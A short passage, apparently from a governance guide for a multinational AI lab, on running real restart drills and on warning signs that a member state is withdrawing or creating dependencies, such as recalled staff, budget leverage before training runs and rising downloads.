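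A paper drill takes less effort but is easier to pass. People tend to say they could restart a run, and discover only when they try that someone in Ottawa has the password they need. A lab should do at least one real drill before its first large training run, when a failure would do little damage.

Between drills, some signs suggest that the design is failing:

- The same engineer's name comes up in every drill, and nobody has started to learn that engineer's job.
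- A member quietly hires people to do work that another member is supposed to do for it.
- A government replaces its senior staff with juniors, or calls people home early.
- Budget demands arrive just before a training run that needs the member's approval.
- Temporary exceptions to the access rules become permanent, or downloads rise before a difficult vote.
- Waits between two stages get longer while each stage still reports that it is on schedule.
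- The annual attempt to rebuild a stage from the archive fails, or somebody keeps postponing it.

Most of these have innocent explanations. A government may call an engineer home because her mother is ill, and downloads rise before any deadline. But if several involve the same member at once, the lab should run that member's drill earlier than planned and find a second owner for whatever the member controls alone.
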